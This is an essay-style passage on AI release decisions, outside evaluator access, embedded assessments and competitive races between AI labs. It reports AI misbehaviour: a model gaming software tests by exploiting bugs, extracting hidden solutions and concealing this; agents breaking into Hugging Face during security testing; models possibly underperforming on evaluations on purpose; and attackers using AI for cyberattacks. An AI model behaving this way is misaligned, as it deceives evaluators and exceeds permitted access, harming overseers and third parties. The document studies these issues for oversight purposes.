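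The October figure may exaggerate the number of separate attacks, because a company and its contractor sometimes both report the same leak. It may also miss attacks, because the regulator left out most financial and telecommunications firms. The regulator's table does not record whether the attackers used AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks to AI tools, but without a count of AI-assisted attacks, nobody can say how much of the fivefold increase would have happened anyway.

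On 5 December the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the Trump administration's term for AI. It describes largely automated campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not identify the attackers, but Microsoft found that state-backed groups in China and North Korea were using Artex, as were hackers who wanted money, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*.

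Judging the releases would require knowing which models the attackers used. The NCSC mentioned both "cheap, capable open models" and illegal resellers of access to hosted models, but gave no figures for either. Victims can recognise Artex by its traces in their network traffic, but these do not necessarily reveal which model generated the instructions.

A company can act against misuse only if it hosts the model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The company noticed the activity, closed the accounts and warned the victims. Resellers make this harder, because the company sees only the reseller's account.

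Researchers had given plenty of warning. In 2025 a group at Berkeley published a set of about a thousand programs with known flaws, on which the best model at the time succeeded about 13% of the time, according to Carlini. Later that year Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 66% when given 30 attempts at each program. Repeated attempts are realistic, because a hacker can easily tell when an attack has worked. The NCSC had earlier judged it highly likely that, in the years to 2027, AI tools would spread the ability to break into computers to more states and criminals. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about risk could go out of date within months (Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026)).

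On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate of software repairs. So tests found the ability well before the harm became visible, and the difficulty was getting companies and their customers to act on the results.

Holding back GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, just as the rise began, would probably have made little difference to these attacks. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness, that their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. An attacker does not need the world's best model just to find a forgotten password quickly. An earlier delay to the cheap open models might have given organisations more time to prepare,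 though many of them had tolerated the same weaknesses for years.

More testing would also have carried some risk. In summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests. In the most famous case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What people would have lost by waiting

Delaying a release also harms people, though they are harder to identify. Software makers are using AI to find and repair flaws before criminals can exploit them. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November 2026 that the makers of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand flaws in the previous month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Not all of these flaws would have led to an attack, and a company could provide this benefit by giving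 selected defenders access to the model without releasing it to everyone.

Ordinary users benefit as well. *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) tested 453 professionals on writing tasks from their own occupations, with a randomly chosen half allowed to use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40% less time, and independent graders rated their work 18% higher. The experiment covered only short tasks, so it does not show that whole jobs became 40% faster.

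A chatbot may relieve the kind of distress that worries critics. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College, in a trial with 210 adults. After four weeks, the symptoms of users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, a larger improvement than in a group still waiting for access. This result is encouraging for chatbots in general, but it is weak support for releasing one early, because the researchers trained Therabot for therapy, monitored its conversations for signs of danger, and ran the trial before offering it to the public.

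A delay postpones all the benefits of a model, but it prevents lasting harm only if the developer or someone else uses the time well. A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that a model has a fault which does harm *h* per month until the company fixes it, and that a smaller harm *k* remains afterwards. The model's benefit is *b* per month. If the company releases at once, it takes *F* months to find and fix the fault. If it waits, it finds the fault in *T* months of research. Waiting is better when

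*F*(*h* − *k*) > *T*(*b* − *k*).

The left side is the harm that the public avoids, and the right side is the net benefit it gives up. For the flattering update, *F* was about five days and *T* perhaps one. Users would have kept the previous version of GPT-4o, so *b* was only the improvement over that version, and waiting was clearly better. For dangerous replies to people with delusions, *F* was nearly three years, while a few months of work with clinicians might have found many of these replies. But when ChatGPT was new, a delay would have left people with no comparable product, so *b* was much larger.

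The formula assumes that the research would have found the fault and that the company can still fix it after release, though a fix may be impossible if the model has open weights. It also measures hours of saved work and suicides on the same scale. Anyone who rejects that comparison can still use the formula to see which facts are missing.

### The world in which the companies waited

The most important missing fact is what would have happened if OpenAI had waited instead of releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Without knowing that, researchers cannot measure everything the release caused. Drug trials use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the drug, which works because one patient's pill does not affect another patient. A chatbot's release also changes what competitors build, what schools allow and which emails criminals send, so people who never use it cannot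 serve as an unaffected comparison group.

Comparing the years before and after a release can't establish how much harm the release caused, because too much else changes. In Japan, new attack programs, better models and perhaps more thorough reporting arrived at around the same time. An absence of harm is also hard to interpret. Disinformation may have had little effect on the 2024 elections because the fears were exaggerated, or because five years of warnings had led platforms and voters to prepare.

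Occasionally a government restriction allows a small comparison between people with and without access to a model. Italy's privacy regulator had ChatGPT blocked for most of April 2023, and *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the output of programmers there with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without the chatbot, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. The result is surprising, but it covers only one profession for a few weeks, and determined users could get around the block.

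A company could learn more by releasing a model in randomly chosen regions first and comparing them with the rest. This would work fairly well for effects on users, such as loneliness or the speed of their work, but not for hacking, because someone in a region with the model can attack computers in a region without it.

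## Who outside the company can study a model before release?

A company decides which outsiders may study its unreleased models, unless a law requires otherwise. It usually picks paid red teamers, a few specialist evaluators and government institutes, while most university researchers get the model on launch day with everyone else. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to let small teams of evaluators work inside their offices. These teams can see far more than earlier testers could, though the companies keep some control over what the teams publish.

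| Route | What outsiders can use | Usual time | Can they publish? | Who can remove material? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid red teaming | The model's replies, sometimes without safeguards | A few hours to several months | Rarely; the company reports the results | The company |
| Contract with an evaluator | Replies, often with the written reasoning and a version that refuses less | Days to a few weeks | Yes, but often only with the company's approval | The company |
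| Government institute | Much the same, plus the government's own secret knowledge | Days to a few weeks | Yes | The institute, and the company where their agreement allows it |
| Researcher access programme | Usually a model already on sale, free or at a discount | None before release | Yes | Nobody |
| Embedded assessment | Internal models, records and some staff | Weeks to months, not tied to a release | Yes | The company, if the information is confidential |

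### Red teamers, evaluators and governments

Paid red teamers work for the company. OpenAI set up a standing network of outside experts in 2023, offering to pay them for each project and warning applicants that confidentiality agreements often covered the work. Labenz lost his access to GPT-4 for discussing it with others. Red teamers can find serious faults, but the public normally learns of these only if the company reports them in a system card.

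Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research use their own methods and report the results under their own names. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside testers of o3 both early versions and the final launch candidates. But evaluators cannot always publish freely. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the summary (METR, 2026).

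METR had obtained better terms when it studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies had no right to approve its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but each could remove private information about itself. A company could also withdraw without a public announcement, as long as it had not yet approved the use of any such information.

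An evaluator that depends on companies for future access has a reason to be polite about them, even when nobody edits its report. METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

Government institutes have mostly tested under voluntary agreements too. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major models before and after release. That autumn the institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch, but they published their report four weeks after it.

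Researcher access programmes normally cover models that have already been released to customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given academics free credit to query their models, which makes research cheaper, and the academics can publish what they like.

### Asking questions and looking inside

Most outside testers have only black-box access. A model's replies can prove that it has an ability, such as writing a working attack, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the model may have refused, misunderstood the task or done badly on purpose. Charnock and colleagues, in their paper on external access, recommend giving testers a version that does not refuse, along with its written reasoning, which can help them tell a refusal from a real failure.

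METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol but could not get a reliable estimate of its time horizon. This is roughly the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a skilled person. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

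With "grey-box" access, testers can also see some of the model's internal numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. This can save a lot of work. Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who only reads replies needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. With the probabilities, a tester can instead supply the answer and calculate how likely the model was to write it by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. But this works only for an answer the tester has already thought of.

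"White-box" access lets testers examine everything inside the model and train it further. If they suspect the model is doing badly on a test on purpose, they can train it briefly on correct answers. If its score then rises more than so little training could explain, that suggests the model already had the ability. ARC could not run this check on GPT-4.

Researchers with access to the training data can search it for the test questions. Finding them would make a high score less impressive. Researchers can also use records of the training to check whether developers accidentally rewarded deception.

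Charnock and colleagues think black-box access may be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a significant jump in capability. They recommend white-box access and comprehensive information for cases such as a step change in capability, or a release that depends on the evaluators' results. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking made it a good candidate for the deepest access.

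*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and his co-authors, defines four levels of confidence that an audit can provide. It places the best current practice at the first level and calls for the leading companies to reach the second soon. An auditor at the fourth level could rule out any important deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

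### How long outsiders get

Several recent test periods are public.

| What outsiders studied | Who | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, 2025 | Apollo Research and the UK institute | Less than a week each |
| GPT-6 Astra before release, 2026 | Apollo Research | Three days |
| Internal models at four companies, February to March 2026 | METR | Four weeks |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents, March 2026 | One person from METR | Three weeks |
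| OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, July to August 2026 | METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, published October 2026 | One person each from METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks |
| AI's effect on the speed of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | METR | Eleven weeks |

The longer periods all concern what happens inside a company, while the two models awaiting release got a few days each. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives a good reason to spend more time on internal use. It points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But a long study of a company's monitoring does little to show whether an outsider has properly examined a newly released model.

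### Evaluators in the office

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes giving independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually on its premises. METR tried this first in March 2026, when its staff member at Anthropic found several previously unknown weaknesses in the company's monitoring.

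The idea of hosting outside evaluators at AI companies became popular after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's offices, but they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators permanently, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

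Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six members have company equipment and a workspace. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto publication. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations, each with a narrower task.

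| Assessor | Subject | People and time | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and practices | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people, four months | OpenAI can request redactions and approves which staff Apollo may freely talk to |
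| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, then its monitoring | Two assessments planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed scope |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Continuing collaboration | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Transluce cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |

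OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like". It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She thinks conversations with staff matter because "They tell you what you're missing."

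If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

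In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because a researcher whose main readers work at OpenAI is closer to a consultant than to an auditor, though Goodfire's help could still make OpenAI's models safer.

Transluce negotiated some useful protections. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs and facilities, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, will receive the full findings, including the parts the public cannot see.

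METR's work at Anthropic gives the best idea so far of how much outsiders can learn this way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

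Readers cannot check most of the reasoning about risk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions and describe the important gaps, which is better than redacting without disclosure, but the public still has to take METR's word for much of the assessment.

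Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has only authority that Anthropic can revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

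But METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR forms its own judgements. It does not answer Gyges's point about authority, since Anthropic could ignore the disagreement.

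### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, a few weeks after Altman's promise, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. The Associated Press covered both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

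The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported hearing that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge who is right without knowing what the three shared and what they had permission to share. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule by giving an evaluator information it needed. Either way, the dismissals make the limits on Apollo's conversations more worrying, because an employee who isn't on the approved list and has just seen three colleagues lose their jobs has a strong reason not to contact an assessor.

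### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit access. An evaluator with a version of a model that never refuses requests could use it to plan a cyberattack, and someone who works with several companies might carry one company's methods to another. Access to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words makes testing more efficient, but it can also help an outsider work out the model's size and design.

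Attackers also target outside evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. METR (2026) had explained in February that, to reduce the damage from a leak, it tells only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

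These risks are a better argument for careful arrangements than for keeping evaluators out. Evaluators who work on the company's premises and computers have a harder time taking secrets away. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where companies also have secrets to protect. They would let a developer redact sensitive information but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. This rule can be hard to enforce, because a fact about a training method may be both embarrassing to the developer and valuable to a competitor.

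Cost is a weaker objection. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took roughly half a year of one person's work, a trivial expense compared with developing a leading model. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026 and does not need the companies' money. Qualified people may be harder to find than funding, and outsiders take up the time of busy specialists. A longer test may also delay a launch.

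### Researchers without an invitation

Researchers whom the company has not invited must wait until a model is released to study it, and even then many companies' terms of service forbid red teaming. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and several hundred people signed an open letter in support. They objected that companies could suspend or sue people for testing models in the public interest. Midjourney had already suspended an artist who was documenting how closely its image generator could reproduce film stills.

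Longpre and colleagues asked for two kinds of protection. Under a legal safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue people who did research in good faith and reported faults responsibly. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities vouch for them and by giving suspended researchers a fair appeal. The technical protection matters because a researcher who loses access cannot finish the work, even if the company never sues.

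Some companies have changed their rules. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed stress testing by people who disclosed faults appropriately. Several companies also pay for certain jailbreaks, but only for the kinds of faults they ask people to look for. In January 2026 Brundage and his co-authors still listed safe harbours among the reforms needed from governments and developers.

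### Is any of this academic research?

Academics normally work free of a company's control and give others enough information to repeat what they did. Ordinary access programmes allow this, but only after release. Evaluators who have access before release must accept a set scope, a deadline or redactions. In its study of Anthropic, METR's freedom to reach conclusions was fairly close to an academic's, but nobody else can repeat the study from the published evidence.

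None of the organisations with embedded staff is a university. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It has also held early discussions with Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who devised the gradient of release and is now Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

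Companies could make pre-release testing more academic by reserving some places for university teams and keeping each tested version available afterwards so that others could check the results. They would probably also have to loosen their terms, because many American universities refuse research contracts that let a sponsor block publication. Those universities could not easily have accepted the conditions under which METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

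## Does it matter that a competitor would have released anyway?

A competitor's plans can excuse part of the harm that follows a release, but rarely all of it. If the nearest rival was six months behind, the company that went first is responsible for about six months of harm, and partly responsible if it made others rush. The excuse is strongest when a less careful rival is only weeks away. It fails if the companies could have agreed to wait, which several of their leaders said in 2026 they wanted to do.

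### Putting numbers on the excuse

The excuse depends on a prediction that a rival will soon release a model of about the same ability, whatever the company does. If that is true, holding back only delays the harm briefly. Many defenders add that a company that waits loses customers, money and influence to a less careful rival.

Suppose a model causes 10 units of harm a month and a rival will release an equal model six months later. After that, people could do the same harm with the rival's model, so the first company's release adds 6 × 10 = 60 units. The rival's plans therefore excuse only the harm from the seventh month onwards. The release would add 10 units if the rival were one month behind, and 240 if it were two years behind.

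The first release may also hurry the rival. If the rival cuts its testing short to catch up, and its model then causes 3 more units a month than it otherwise would have, that adds 36 units in a year. The first company is only partly to blame for those 36 units, because the rival chose to shorten its testing.

A careless rival is a weaker reason to release first than it may seem. Suppose the rival's model would cause 15 units of harm a month if everyone used it, and half of its users would choose the more careful company's model if they could. Total harm would then fall to 12.5 units a month, and it would take two years of this 2.5-unit reduction to make up for the 60 units caused by going first. But the careful company could get the same reduction by launching on the same day as its rival, so going first helps only if people tend to stay with the first chatbot they try.

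The same reasoning applies to the benefits of a model. A company that brings a useful product forward by six months can take credit only for the work it saves in those six months.

The excuse that a competitor would have released anyway is weaker the further ahead a company is, because the company can use its lead for research and still launch first. A month-long trial with volunteers would let the nearest rival launch first if the company were one week ahead, but not if it were six months ahead.

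The calculation is misleading when several companies use it at once. Suppose five companies will reach the same ability one month apart. The leader can truthfully say that holding back would prevent only 10 units of harm, one month's worth, and each of the others can say that holding back would prevent none. But if all five waited an extra six months, they would prevent 60 units.

### A mathematical model of a race

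*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) used game theory to study how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of precautions *s*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

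Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care which of them wins if *e* is 0, but consider losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, including itself. A team that reduces its precautions by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the team also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster if it wins, and it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain and the loss are equal:

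*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Extra competitors make this race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, while the gain from cutting precautions stays the same.

If the teams know each other's abilities, the leader can calculate how much caution its lead allows. It takes precautions equal to its lead in ability over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 takes a tenth of full precautions, and the chance of a disaster is 90%.

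The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a race in which *μ* is 2, so the full range of ability counts for twice as much as the full range of precautions.

| Race | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
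| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams can make the race safer, as an exception to the rule about extra teams, if each team knows only its own ability and ability matters enough. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

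These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, there is one race with one winner, precautions always slow a team down, and every team dislikes the others equally. In reality, AI companies release new models repeatedly, several can prosper at the same time, and a careless one may lose customers. The three researchers were also writing about the first transformative AI, which is a much bigger prize than a few months' lead in chatbots.

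The model is more useful for identifying what makes a race worse, such as competitors knowing how close they are to each other. Real companies reveal a lot to their rivals by publishing test scores when they launch a language model. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for example, compared GPT-4's scores with those of Google's PaLM. This complicates the case for more openness, since competitors can use the same results that inform the public to judge their position.

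The model is also a warning to companies that use the excuse. In its terms, a company convinced that a rival's victory would be terrible has high enmity, and teams with high enmity accept more risk to win.

### Did the releases speed up the race?

OpenAI tried to answer this question before it launched GPT-4. It asked forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions how the timing, publicity and commercial terms of the launch would affect "acceleration risk". This was its term for the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad practices and bring powerful AI sooner. The forecasters predicted that delaying the launch by another six months would reduce acceleration, and so would giving it less publicity than GPT-3 had received.

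OpenAI published these predictions in the GPT-4 system card on the day it launched the model, without the further delay. It gave no figures, so readers cannot tell whether the forecasters expected a delay to slow rivals by days or months. The company also wrote that publicizing a product quietly has a limited effect when the product has new abilities that people can easily use. It had learned this from recent launches, probably including ChatGPT's.

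In the same document, OpenAI quoted its charter's promise to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise would end a race between two companies, but only if OpenAI accepted that its rival was safety-conscious.

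Google is the clearest example of a company that changed course after ChatGPT. It had announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 but let the public try it only in a limited test. In December 2022 The New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. In January 2023 the paper described an internal presentation on how Google would "recalibrate" the risk it accepted in releasing AI. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch.

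Bloomberg reported that April that one Google employee who tested Bard before its release had called it "a pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI principles work, had overruled colleagues who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that senior leaders had made the decision and approved a limited, experimental launch. Microsoft had welcomed the competition. When it launched its Bing chatbot, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance".

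Nobody can say when Google would have released a chatbot if OpenAI had waited. But the timing, Google's reported change in attitude to risk and its staff's complaints all suggest that ChatGPT made Google hurry.

Google's earlier caution also supports the other side, because withholding its model LaMDA did not stop former employees from releasing chatbots elsewhere. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on LaMDA and wanted to release it, left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI. They opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In 2024 a mother sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

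Anthropic also held back a chatbot. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It launched Claude in March 2023, on the same day as GPT-4, and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner examined this decision later that year in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. The report is about costly signals, statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it does not mean them. Any company can say that it doesn't want a race, but Anthropic gave up months of sales and publicity by waiting until another company had a similar product. *Decoding Intentions* treats this as a credible sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the rush that followed ChatGPT.

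The delay postponed the start of that rush by at most about half a year, assuming Claude was good enough in 2022 to have the effect ChatGPT had. It also left OpenAI with the famous product. Both fit the defenders' argument that a company that holds back alone gives up a lot and achieves little, but half a year is the same length of time as in the 60-unit example.

The delay also wasn't a reliable guide to what Anthropic would do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes a "type shift" problem with costly signals between governments, in which a sincere signal may not reassure anyone if the sender's aims can change. The same applies to companies. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors' best models, and it has been among the leaders ever since.

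### Competition in the companies' own rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its own safety requirements if another company releases a model with dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI does, and so limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. To lower its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the release has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to support this claim.

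These conditions make the policy narrower than the usual excuse, because a rival must already have released something, not just be expected to. But if that rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could have weak ones and still be more protective. The main protection is therefore OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk. The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2025).

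Competitors also affect OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This is a reasonable way to measure the risk a release adds, but it also means that each dangerous release can make the next one look more acceptable.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally on the grounds that less careful developers might continue. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this change did not depend on any particular rival acting first.

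The arithmetic partly supports the new policy's rule that Anthropic must hold back only when it is in the lead, since only the leader's delay changes when a new ability first reaches the public. But when several companies are nearly level, each can believe another is ahead, and then none of them has to wait.

Anthropic's argument also depends on its being more careful than its competitors, which outsiders find hard to check. In August 2026, OpenAI unusually seemed the more cautious of the two. It announced that it was pausing some of its work, days after Anthropic had concluded in a 186-page report that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but almost any company can find a reason to think its rivals are less careful.

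OpenAI's pause is a small test of the claim that no company can slow down alone. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be critically dangerous at hacking, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to OpenAI's research from the new security work, and estimates that the company's expanded monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Yet OpenAI released Astra 16 days after the announcement and said that it had overtaken Anthropic.

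However, two weeks is much less than six months. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later joined OpenAI, explained in June 2026 why even short delays hurt companies, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). A company recovers a large part of a model's cost in the few months after release. Competitors then catch up and profits shrink, so every week of delay shortens the most profitable period. This explains why companies hurry, but it does not show that the public would be worse off if they waited.

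### Attempts to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause development. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reproduces the statement and emphasises that the signatories wanted to prepare for a slowdown, not start one immediately.

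Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. The signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as well as senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta. Almost nobody from Elon Musk's company signed. The statement had strong support among leaders, but an early count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, found that only about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

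On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow down together and improve their safety measures. Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei acknowledged that competition law might be an obstacle and suggested that the US government could mediate or at least permit the companies' discussions.

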